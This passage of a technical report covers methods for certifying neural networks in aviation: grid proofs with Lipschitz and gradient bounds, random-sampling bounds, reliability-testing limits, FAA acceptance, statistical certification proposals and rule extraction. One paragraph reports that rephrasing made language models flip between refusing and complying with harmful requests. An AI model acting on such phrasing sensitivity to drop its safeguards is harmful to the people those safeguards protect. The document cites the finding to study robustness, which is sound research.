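where s₂ is the largest value of the second derivative of g, about 0.770 for tanh. In the example, K′ is 0.770 × (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 3.46.

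Now take a straight line from corner j to a point x in the cell, and let m_j be the slope of the output along that line as it leaves the corner. The slope can change along the way, but only at a rate of K′, so

f(x) ≤ y_j + m_j d_j + ½K′ d_j²

The lower limit is the same with ½K′ d_j² subtracted. Averaging over the corners, as before, gives

ȳ + m_min D_max − ½K′ D₂ ≤ f(x) ≤ ȳ + m_max D_max + ½K′ D₂

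Here m_min and m_max are the lowest and highest slopes from any corner towards any point in the cell. D₂ is the largest possible average of the squared distances, which equals half the sum of the squared steps.

The slopes have to point into the cell. Between 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the network's slope is 0.0215 at the left end and −0.0363 at the right. Moving into the interval from the right means moving left, which reverses the sign, so the output first rises in both directions and m_max is 0.0363. The upper bound is

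0.5892 + 0.0363 × 0.05 + ½ × 3.46 × 0.005 ≈ 0.600

The neighbouring interval, from 0.7 to 0.8, gives a slightly higher bound of 0.601, the highest in the domain. Eleven outputs and eleven gradients thus give about as tight a bound as 126 outputs without gradients. Halving the step also divides the term with K′ by four.

### Bounding the error against a table

The same reasoning applies to the difference between a network f and a look-up table φ. In 2001, Zakrzewski described measuring the error at the grid points and using the maximal growth rates of both functions to bound it in between. The patent develops the version with gradients. Let ē be the mean error at the corners of a cell, and let m_min and m_max now describe the slopes of the error. Then

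ē + m_min D_max − ½(K′_f + K′_φ)D₂ ≤ f(x) − φ(x) ≤ ē + m_max D_max + ½(K′_f + K′_φ)D₂

The constant K′_φ is an upper bound on how fast the table's gradient can change. Inside a cell, interpolation is linear along each axis, so the slope for one input can change only when another input changes. Suppose the fuel mass rises from 400 to 404 kg along one edge of a cell and from 410 to 416 kg along the opposite edge. K′_φ must be large enough to cover this difference in slope. In a table with one input, the slope is constant within each cell, so K′_φ is zero.

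The test grid has to match the table's grid or subdivide it, because the table's slope changes abruptly from one cell to the next and a single gradient constant would not hold across that change.

To see how much gradients help, suppose a table stores the exact outputs of the example network at the eleven points from 0 to 1. Comparing the two at those points shows no error. Between the points, the table follows straight lines but the network's output curves, so they differ by up to about 0.0035.

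If engineers use only the growth rates, they must add the network's constant of 2.5 to the table's steepest slope of about 1.48. The error bound is then 3.98 × 0.05, or about 0.199 in either direction, which is more than fifty times the true maximum. With the gradient version, they can prove that the error lies between −0.008 and 0.016.

Adding the growth rates allows for one function rising while the other falls. But a well-trained network has nearly the same slope as the table it replaces, so the slopes mostly cancel in the error. The gradient version uses this cancellation.

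Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, extended the procedure to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings. The grid then covers the physical state of the tank. The constant for the whole chain, from the tank's state through the simulated readings to the estimate, is the network's constant times the simulation's, K_f K_ψ. The patent gives the constant for the gradient as K_f K′_ψ + K′_f K_ψ². Because K_ψ is squared, a sensitive sensor can make the bound much looser. If the readings can change by 3 units for each unit of change in the tank's state, K′_f is multiplied by 9.

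### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

A grid with N intervals for each of n inputs has (N + 1)ⁿ points. In his 2004 patent application, Zakrzewski worked through an example with 20 intervals per input, which he called a rather coarse grid. He assumed that one evaluation of the network and the reference function takes 100 cycles, so a 2 GHz processor completes 20 million evaluations a second.

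| Inputs | Test points | Running time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

Faster hardware does little for the last case. A computer a million times faster would still need over 400,000 years.

These figures hold the number of intervals per input constant, so they understate the running time needed to hold the precision constant. The distance D_max grows with the number of inputs, so the same step leaves a wider margin. If every input runs from 0 to 1, 20 intervals give a margin of 0.025K for one input, 0.076K for five and 0.110K for ten. To restore the 0.025K margin, five inputs need 61 intervals each, or 916 million points, which would take about 46 seconds. Ten inputs need 89 intervals each, and the running time rises from ten days to about 55,000 years.

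Extra precision also requires a larger increase in test points when there are more inputs. Halving the margin doubles the number of points for one input but multiplies it by about 32 for five inputs and about 1,000 for ten. Gradients and local constants allow a coarser grid, but the number of corners still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

For sensor-based estimators, the size of the grid depends on how many quantities describe the physical state, not on how many sensors there are. The tank in Zakrzewski's patent has five such quantities, so a grid with 20 intervals along each needs 4.08 million points. He thought the method suitable for low-dimensional problems such as measuring fuel, estimating an aircraft's weight and monitoring the health of its components.

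Time-delay networks soon have too many inputs for the grid method. A network that receives four signals and keeps the current reading and four earlier ones of each has 20 inputs. The driving network of Cheng and colleagues has 84, which is far too many. Even a single grid cell covering its whole domain has 2⁸⁴ corners, and evaluating the network at all of them would take about 30 billion years at 20 million evaluations a second.

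The random samples that Zakrzewski turned to in 2004 avoid this growth, but they give up certainty for a statement about probability.

### Polynomial networks

Jason Hull and David Ward of Barron Associates, a company in Virginia, worked with Zakrzewski to extend the method to polynomial networks, whose neurons calculate polynomials instead of tanh. They presented the extension in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* at the 2002 American Control Conference. Onboard uses for these networks include virtual sensors, which calculate a quantity instead of measuring it, and controllers that can reconfigure themselves.

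With polynomials, engineers have to fix the input domain before they can calculate K. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so a constant calculated from the weights holds for every input. But the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so no constant works for all inputs. The slope is at most 2 for inputs between 0 and 1, and at most 20 for inputs between 0 and 10.

For a network with several layers, the proof also needs limits on the values passed between layers. Suppose a first layer squares an input between 0 and 3, and a second layer squares the result. The first layer's slope is at most 6. Its output can reach 9, so the second layer's slope is at most 18, and the constant for the two layers together is 6 × 18 = 108. If the surrounding software let through an input of 4, the slope would reach 256 and the proof would no longer apply. Engineers therefore have to verify both the network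 and the code that keeps its inputs within limits.

### What the FAA accepted

Published statements do not show that the FAA approved the grid method, whether by qualifying a software tool that carries out the calculation, accepting the resulting proof for one particular aircraft, or endorsing the method for general use.

The most direct evidence is the 2002 paper's remark that its tool was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA". This shows that the FAA was willing to consider the approach, but not whether it qualified the tool.

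Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) make a stronger claim in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, which catalogues 54 engineering methods from 43 papers. They describe one method, for networks with S-shaped activation functions and fixed weights, as "accepted by US aviation authorities as a valid basis for certification". Their only reference for this entry is Zakrzewski's *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004), which is about random sampling.

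Zakrzewski worked for Goodrich, an aircraft equipment supplier, so he was in a good position to know about an approval. But he also invented the method, and his paper is not an FAA record. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that one person extracted the information from each paper and nobody else checked it. Their entry could be accurate, or it could misstate a report of progress with the regulator as general acceptance.

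The European Patent Office (2003) published a patent on the grid method, but this does not help establish whether the method is safe for use in flight, because patent examiners judge whether an invention is new.

Later documents make a general endorsement look unlikely. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) wrote in the FAA-sponsored study *Verification of Adaptive Systems* that civil aviation had not used adaptive systems. This has little bearing on Zakrzewski's networks, whose weights do not change in operation, and the study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

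*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) is more relevant. (This is Donald Ward, not the David Ward of the 2002 paper.) It reports on an industry project on machine learning whose members included FAA staff and Zakrzewski, by then at Collins Aerospace. The project found little research on the safety assurance of machine learning and called for new standards and guidance. It concluded that the first applications in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that finish training before they enter service.

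The grid method was designed for this kind of system, yet the project's members wrote that its first use was still to come. They might have overlooked an earlier approval for a single fuel gauge, or not counted it as machine learning. They would be less likely to overlook a method that the FAA had endorsed for general use, especially since its inventor was one of them.

FAA approval therefore remains unconfirmed. A qualification record for the 2002 tool, or the certification documents of an aircraft that used such a network, would show whether the agency accepted the grid method.

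## Random sampling in place of proof

The number of tests a grid requires grows with the number of network inputs. To avoid this, Zakrzewski filed a patent application in March 2003 for a method that needs the same number of tests however many inputs the network has. Engineers test the network at random points and accept it only if it stays within the specified limit at all of them.

### The number of samples

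Engineers first choose two small numbers: e, the largest violation probability they will tolerate, and d, the risk they will accept of passing a network that exceeds e. They then draw M random inputs.

Let p be the unknown probability that a random input violates the limit. One sample passes with probability 1 − p, so M independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is e or more, this is at most (1 − e)ᴹ. Zakrzewski requires

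(1 − e)ᴹ ≤ d

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − e), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

M ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − e)

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, engineers need 299 samples. With e = 10⁻⁹ and d = 10⁻⁶, they divide ln(d), about −13.8, by ln(1 − e), about −10⁻⁹, and need about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ samples. At 20 million evaluations a second, the speed assumed earlier for the grid, that takes about 12 minutes. A network with 200 inputs needs the same number of samples as one with two, although each evaluation of a larger network takes somewhat longer.

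The formula works only because a single violation ends the test. Zakrzewski first tried a general bound that also covers runs with some violations, but its sample count grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e. For the same e and d, it requires about 7 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 11,000 years at the same speed. The extra samples are needed only to cover runs with violations, and an engineer who sees violations will reject the network anyway. In his 2004 conference paper, Zakrzewski called the improved method a viable alternative to the grid on the computers of the day.

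Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than increasing precision. Reducing d from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples, while dividing e by ten multiplies it by ten.

### What a run without violations shows

The number d means that if the violation probability p were 10⁻⁹ or more, a run this clean would happen at most once in a million attempts. It is not the probability that the accepted network is bad. To calculate that, engineers need a prior, meaning how likely they thought each value of p was before testing.

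Zakrzewski considers a prior in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The required number of samples hardly changes, and the probability that the next random input violates the limit is 1/(M + 2), or about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ after the 12-minute run. He considers this prior conservative because, under it, a network that fails 95% of the time is as likely as one that fails 5% of the time. He also warns that an analyst can skew the result by choosing a convenient prior. If the prior rules out all values of p above some threshold, no amount of evidence can change that.

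Random sampling can still miss a region where the network fails, and with many inputs that region can be wide. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and the samples are spread evenly. A cube that fills a billionth of the domain spans 1.6% of each input's range with five inputs, 13% with ten and 35% with twenty.

Zakrzewski's random method does not use the weights, but a Lipschitz constant would bound how bad a missed failure could be. If the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, a large violation at one point implies smaller violations around it. With five inputs, an error that exceeded the limit by more than about 0.023K anywhere would make the failing region larger than a billionth of the domain. The same reasoning gives no useful bound with twenty inputs.

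The probability also depends on how engineers draw the samples. Suppose they sample ten inputs evenly, but the aircraft in service uses only a tenth of each input's range. It then uses 10⁻¹⁰ of the whole domain, and only one or two of the 14 billion samples are likely to fall there. The network could fail everywhere the aircraft flies and still have a good chance of passing. Zakrzewski recommends sampling each region in proportion to how often the system will visit it, where engineers know this. If the network's outputs influence its later inputs, as in a flight controller, engineers may have to simulate the whole system to learn how often it visits each region.

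Checking the error on random samples requires a trusted reference value for each input, as the grid method does. But for a controller, Zakrzewski notes, engineers need only judge whether each simulated run succeeded, without knowing the correct output at every moment. Since a sample can be one long simulated run, the method can also be used on recurrent networks, which feed earlier outputs back into the calculation. A grid can't cover their endless sequences of past inputs.

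The random numbers also need checking, because computers generate them by a fixed procedure that eventually repeats. Even for a network with one input, a generator that repeats after 2³² numbers (about 4.3 billion) would start over less than a third of the way through the 12-minute run.

### From one execution to one flight hour

The 12-minute run limits the probability of a violation per execution, but aviation requirements are usually per flight hour. A network that runs ten times a second executes 36,000 times an hour. To keep the hourly probability below 10⁻⁹, the probability per execution must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. (Zakrzewski's application gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³, which is ten times too high.) With d still at 10⁻⁶, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or 288 days at 20 million a second. Engineers could divide the work among many processors.

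He points out that one bad output may be harmless, because other components often filter out brief errors. Suppose the system fails only after three bad outputs in a row. If the three were independent, the probability of failure would be p³, so p could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵ and about 460,000 samples would be enough.

Bad outputs are not independent, however, as Zakrzewski acknowledges. The fuel in a tank moves very little in a tenth of a second, so an input that causes a bad output will probably be followed by a similar input. If bad outputs always came in runs of three or more, the filter would give no protection. Engineers therefore have to model how inputs follow one another before they can justify using the smaller number of samples.

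### The older case against relying on tests

A decade earlier, Butler and Finelli (1993) had argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish such low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated that one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

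Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and asked how long it would take to reach the required reliability. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they derived a simple formula. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

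t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the software run for a billion hours without failure, or start with a strong and well-founded belief that it is reliable.

Rushby applies this to aircraft in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. All the aeroplanes of one type may fly about 10⁹ hours in total, while engineers can test for about 10⁵. (The ten million hours given earlier was his figure for a fleet of only 100.) By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 10⁵ hours without failure has about a one in 10,000 chance of running for another 10⁹ hours without failure.

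### What faster tests change

Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days if each run took a tenth of a second. They thought this would not help with flight control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second and tends to use all the computing power available. Testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

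Zakrzewski's fuel gauge is an easier case, because a program can compare each answer with the reference automatically and run the tests much faster than the gauge runs in flight. At ten executions a second, the 12-minute run corresponds to about 383,000 hours of operation, more than Rushby's 10⁵ hours of flight testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of a billion hours without a violation is 0.04% after this run and 93% after the 288-day run. Both running times assume 20 million evaluations a second. At a million a second, which Zakrzewski calls rather optimistic for a typical application, a single processor would need nearly four hours for the first run and about 16 years for the second. Fast computers therefore solve the problem of test time only if the network and its reference are quick to calculate or engineers can use many processors.

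Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they argued that doubts about the test equipment then matter more, including doubts about the oracle, which decides whether an answer is correct. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the reference function is wrong in some important way, extra samples can't reduce that chance, so choosing d = 10⁻⁶ makes little difference when the doubt about the reference function is 10,000 times larger.

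Sampling the network by itself also leaves out the sensors, the processor and the rest of the aircraft. Rushby thinks that even high-fidelity simulation won't establish the reliability required. He would rely partly on assurance, the close examination of requirements, design and code, to build confidence that the software has no faults at all. If P is the probability that it has none, and q is its hourly failure probability if it has some, then the probability of surviving n hours is

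P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

With P = 0.9, this stays above 90% however large n is. An operator could start with a few aircraft and use each period of failure-free flying to justify the next, larger one.

Rushby writes that machine learning lacks the requirements and visible design on which assurance depends. A grid proof could provide part of what is missing for a network that replaces a trusted table, since it shows that no input in the domain violates the limit. Random sampling can't do this because it shows only that violations are rare.

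### Persuading a regulator

Zakrzewski expected regulators to resist a method that admits a chance of error, so he prepared several arguments for it. Aerospace engineers already use random simulation to check control algorithms too complicated to analyse exactly. A network that estimates fuel resembles a sensor, and engineers already describe sensor faults statistically. He also argued that the reference simulation only approximates the aircraft, so an extra failure probability of 10⁻⁹ adds little to the existing uncertainty.

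The comparison with simulation is reasonable because it appeals to an existing practice. The argument about approximation is weaker than it looks. If the uncertainty in the simulation's error is much larger than 10⁻⁹, the extra risk from sampling is negligible, but engineers also can't claim 10⁻⁹ for the aircraft.

Some later writers on ordinary software were more favourable to statistical evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He expected standards to omit quantification for that reason, and thought engineers who merely followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence people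 can collect about it.

### A proposal for statistical certification in 2026

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose statistical certification for many kinds of high-risk AI. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act call for safety assessments before a system enters the market but do not specify an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system does not exceed that rate.

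The scheme's proponents defend it mainly on the grounds that it requires only a network's inputs and outputs. An outside assessor could test a commercial network without seeing its weights and repeat the test after each update. Anyone who ran the same test under the published conditions could confirm or refute the certificate.

RoMA randomly alters one input, such as a photograph, many times. For each altered version, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

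Zakrzewski's method counts violations, so it takes billions of samples to support a claim of one in a billion. RoMA can produce such a figure from far fewer because it extrapolates. On a bell curve, a score lies more than six standard deviations above the average about one time in a billion. But a thousand samples fall mostly in the middle of the curve and provide very little evidence of its shape that far out. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails when the scores don't follow a bell curve, which often happens when testers add typing errors to a language model's input.

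In the cited comparisons, RoMA came close to the exact answer. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. In a test with a language model, it estimated robustness at 94.44%, and the true value was 94.61%. These results support using RoMA for ordinary failure rates but not for rates near one in a billion, because the 0.17-percentage-point error in the language model test is 1.7 million times larger than that.

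Another problem is the number of samples gRoMA needs for a small margin of error. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. They say developers can use it to work out the sample size for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but don't give the number. A margin of 10⁻⁹ would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or over 3,600 years at 20 million a second, because the sample size grows with 1/e², where e is the margin. Zakrzewski avoided this growth by accepting only runs without violations. His shortcut doesn't carry over directly, because gRoMA averages estimated probabilities instead of counting passes and failures.

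Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system. They set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often the car meets each. The example shows how a developer would organise the test, but they report no measured failure rate for any braking network, so it doesn't show that a system could pass. They also compare a failure probability per altered image with an hourly limit without converting between them. At ten images a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, 36,000 times the limit.

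Levy and Perl themselves raise many of the objections to the scheme. Random sampling may miss a narrow region of inputs where failure would be catastrophic, and the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. Industry has not adopted either tool, and Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has set the failure rates the scheme needs.

Levy and Perl also draw on a 2025 article that Perl wrote with Stanovsky, Keydar and Habba about approving language models based on benchmark scores. Small changes in phrasing made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Levy and Perl use this finding to argue against relying on benchmarks, but a statistical certificate has the same weakness if users phrase their requests differently from the samples.

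Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail instead of drawing them at random, so a failing region that random tests would hit once in a billion attempts may still be easy to find.

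## What opacity prevents, and rule extraction as a remedy

Grid proofs and random sampling check a network's outputs but don't show what its weights mean. Critics who called networks "black boxes" saw this as a serious obstacle to certification. But they used the phrase for at least four different problems, and a proof about inputs and outputs solves only some of them.

### Four meanings of "black box"

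One complaint was that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single overall error. If engineers prove that the whole network meets a requirement, they don't need to trace that requirement to individual weights. But reviewers also use tracing to find functions that nobody asked for. A proof can replace this check only if it keeps the output within tight bounds across the whole input range, as Zakrzewski's comparison with a look-up table does.

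Another complaint was that nobody could explain a network's individual decisions. Rodvold, who proposed a development process for networks in critical applications, wrote in 1999 that inspecting the weights and connections "yields little explicit information" about why a network produced a certain result. The passage appears in a 2013 post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

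A proof about outputs doesn't answer Rodvold. If a fuel gauge shows 412 kg, a proof can guarantee that the true quantity is within 8 kg of that, but it doesn't explain why the gauge shows 412 rather than 415. How much this matters depends on who or what uses the output. A doctor deciding whether to follow a network's advice may need reasons, while a control program that reads a stability derivative many times a second does not.

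Nusser, whom MIRI also quotes, worried about new inputs, writing in 2009 that it is "not feasible to prove" that a network will perform well on all possible input combinations. Eight years earlier, Zakrzewski had published a way to get such a proof, in the form of a bound over the whole input domain. Nusser's complaint was fair for networks with dozens of inputs, where the grid takes far too long, but wrong for a fuel gauge with three inputs.

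Kurd and Kelly were concerned with hazards, which safety engineers usually look for by listing the function of each part of a system and asking what would happen if that function were missing or wrong. They can't do this with a typical network, because its behaviour is spread over all the weights and no neuron has its own function. A proof can still rule out a hazard that someone has already named, such as an output above a set limit, but engineers can't use it to find hazards that nobody has thought of. A failed proof may produce an input that causes the hazard, but it doesn't show which weights to change.

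### Full coverage from a single test

Because a tanh network has no branches, a single test can cover all its code and still miss a serious fault. The small two-input network from earlier gives 0.827 for the inputs 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose a fault changes the first hidden neuron's weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and −1. Its weighted sum is now 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before, so the output is still 0.827. A tester who runs only this case gets the right answer and full statement coverage from both networks. At the inputs 0 and 1, the correct network gives 0.975 and the faulty one gives −2.646. Further tests would expose the fault, but a tester relying on statement coverage would have no reason to run them because coverage is already 100%.

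Many later networks replace tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Programmers can write this as a branch, which gives coverage a little to measure. Each of these decisions has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that every neuron be on in one test and off in another. Two well-chosen tests may be enough for a whole network, even though 20 ReLU neurons can be on or off in up to 1,048,576 combinations and the network can follow a different linear formula in each.

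A proof that the network's output stays close to a trusted reference serves the purpose of coverage, because an unintended function would make the output differ from the reference. An applicant could therefore argue that the proof satisfies the intent of DO-178B's coverage objectives. This argument is much weaker for a proof of a single safety rule, such as Cheng and colleagues' limit on leftward speed.

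### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

Kurd and Kelly diagrammed what a safety case for a neural network would have to establish. The top goal is that the network be acceptably safe for a specified function in its setting. Four criteria below it, numbered G2 to G5, support it.

| Criterion | What it requires | What a proof about inputs and outputs can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The network represents the intended function, or a part of it | Enough by itself if a trusted reference exists |
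| G3 | Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and learning does not spoil earlier correct outputs | Bounds the outputs of a network with fixed weights |
| G4 | It tolerates faulty inputs | Nothing, unless the proof also covers the faulty inputs |
| G5 | It produces no hazardous outputs | Enough by itself if engineers can state the hazard as a limit on the output |

Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, and a faulty input as one outside the specified input set. Both definitions concern only inputs and outputs, so engineers could meet much of the list without interpreting the network's weights. To meet G4, they could have the surrounding software reject faulty inputs.

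For G2, Kurd and Kelly still wanted more than a study of outputs. They distinguished "pedagogical" techniques, which study the outputs for chosen inputs, from "decompositional" ones, which study individual neurons and weights. Zakrzewski's grid proof doesn't fit either category well. Kurd and Kelly objected that pedagogical techniques such as sensitivity analysis examine only selected inputs, but the grid proof's result holds for every input in the domain.

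Their point about hazard analysis is harder to answer. They suggested building networks from modules, so that engineers could match each module with a function they recognise and then consider how it might fail. They also warned that restricting a network to make it safer could greatly reduce its performance.

### The argument for transparent methods

MIRI took up these complaints with much more capable AI in mind. It described a common view that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, but that people can verify it in more ways if they can inspect how it works. Many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. Logical systems, whose knowledge programmers write out as explicit statements, are usually easier to inspect, and engineers had already applied formal verification to software for flight control and pacemakers. The view suggests investing disproportionately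 in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones more transparent.

MIRI itself raised serious caveats. A system that is transparent when small may not stay transparent as it grows. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a model that stores probabilities linking many variables) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the Bayesian network could be easier to follow, because people can at least query it for the probability of a particular statement. MIRI also doubted that labels such as "logical" or "Bayesian" reliably predict how transparent a system is, since programmers can express the same probabilistic model in either form. It also asked how much of a system's apparent transparency comes from a good user interface.

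The post treats several meanings of opacity as one. It cites Nusser on unproven behaviour and Rodvold on unexplained results as evidence for the same view, although a proof would address only Nusser's concern. Where a trusted reference exists, engineers can get a guarantee for an opaque network, so the case for transparent methods is weaker. The case is unaffected where people need to understand decisions or look for hazards that nobody has identified.

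MIRI mentioned rule extraction as one way to make networks more suitable for safety-critical work, but judged the existing methods fairly primitive and not yet widely applicable.

### Proving rules with validity intervals

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then statements that people can read. Most early methods converted each neuron into one or a few rules and treated its incoming weights as the conditions. This works only if individual neurons stand for recognisable things, which they don't in most networks.

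In the mid-1990s, Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proposed proving rules about the network as a whole. A rule has the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", where a box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Validity-interval analysis tries to prove the rule by contradiction:

1. Give every neuron an interval that its output must lie in. The inputs get the limits from the rule. The output neuron gets the interval that would put the result outside class C.
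2. Convert each neuron's output interval into an interval for its weighted sum. This is possible because the S-shaped function always rises, so each output corresponds to exactly one sum.
3. Find the highest and lowest weighted sums that the previous layer allows, and narrow the neuron's interval accordingly.
4. Work backwards in the same way. Find the highest and lowest values each neuron in the previous layer can take without violating the limits on the next layer.
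5. Repeat until some interval is empty or nothing narrows any further.

After step 2, all the constraints between two neighbouring layers are linear, so a computer can carry out steps 3 and 4 by linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. If an interval is empty, no input in the box can give a result outside C, which proves the rule.

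A small invented network shows why working backwards helps. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and uses the logistic function. Hidden neuron A has the weighted sum 3x₁ − 3x₂, and hidden neuron B has 2x₂ − 2x₁. The output neuron's weighted sum is 5A + 5B − 3, where A and B are the hidden neurons' outputs, and the input belongs to class C if this sum is above 0. The rule to prove is that every input in the allowed range belongs to C.

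A forward calculation alone limits A to between 0.047 and 0.953, and B to between 0.119 and 0.881. The output sum could then be anywhere from −2.17 to 6.17, so the rule might be false. The calculation allows both A and B to be low at once, although the two neurons respond to x₁ − x₂ in opposite directions.

If an input does not belong to C, its output sum is 0 or less, so A + B is at most 0.6.

- B is at least 0.119, so A is at most 0.481. A's weighted sum is then at most −0.077, which means that x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.026.
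- A is at least 0.047, so B is at most 0.553. B's weighted sum is then at most 0.211, which means that x₁ − x₂ is at least −0.106.
- With x₁ − x₂ between −0.106 and −0.026, A is at least 0.421 and B is at least 0.512. Their sum is at least 0.933.

This contradicts the limit of 0.6, so the rule holds for every input in the box. The network's true output ranges from about 0.825 to 0.920, well above the 0.5 that corresponds to a sum of 0.

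The method is sound but incomplete. Thrun points out that it handles each layer of weights separately, which makes the intervals wider than necessary and can prevent it from proving a correct rule. If the intervals stop narrowing before any becomes empty, engineers don't know whether the rule is false or the intervals are just too wide to prove it.

The program must also generate the rules it tries to prove. In one version, it starts with a single example, confirms its class by running the network, and enlarges a box around the example for as long as it can prove that every input in the box belongs to that class. In another, it starts with a box containing all inputs and the rule that they all belong to class C, then splits the box each time the proof fails.

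### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned the geometry of a robot arm with five joints. The arm stood on a table, and some combinations of joint angles would drive its tip into the tabletop. Thrun wanted rules that separated safe combinations from unsafe ones.

Some of the rules were very simple. One classifies the arm as safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule began with ten limits, two for each joint, and the program removed eight of them. The rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions.

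The rest of the space took far more rules.

| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The remaining 15.6% is mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where a wrong answer is most likely to matter.

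Boxes fit slanted or curved boundaries poorly. If a square is cut in half along its diagonal, one rectangle can cover at most half of either triangle without crossing the diagonal. Nine rectangles can cover 90% of the triangle and 99 can cover 99%, but no finite number can cover all of it. With five joint angles, the program needs many more boxes to follow the boundary closely.

Each of Thrun's rules is true of the network, and a computer could check them all against a requirement. But for a person, 10,000 rules are almost as hard to review as a network's weights. This is MIRI's caveat about scale. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that arbitrary networks would ever have rule sets that were both accurate and compact.

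### Rules from a flight-control network

Darrah and colleagues worked on the dynamic cell structure, the network that adapted in flight in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System. Each neuron stores a reference point in the input space. The network assigns each input to the neuron whose point is nearest, and the inputs assigned to a neuron form its region.

This structure suggests one rule per neuron. The algorithm has three steps:

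1. Train the network and record which neuron is nearest to each training input.
2. For each neuron, collect its training inputs and find the smallest and largest value of each variable.
3. Write these limits as the conditions of a rule. The conclusion is the neuron's category or, if the network estimates quantities, the range of each quantity.

One of the resulting flight rules applies when the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, the angle of attack between 2.15 and 2.46 degrees, and the sideslip angle between −0.079 and 0.004 degrees. Its conclusions include a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for one of the stability derivatives.

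An engineer can read this rule and compare its ranges with the requirements. Darrah and colleagues describe a fault that this comparison would catch. If programmers start the network with its first two neurons at zero, which seems harmless, the regions may extend to speeds and altitudes outside the permitted range, and the rules would show this. Engineers can also compare rules for neighbouring regions to check whether the derivatives change smoothly, even when no requirement states exactly how smooth the change should be.

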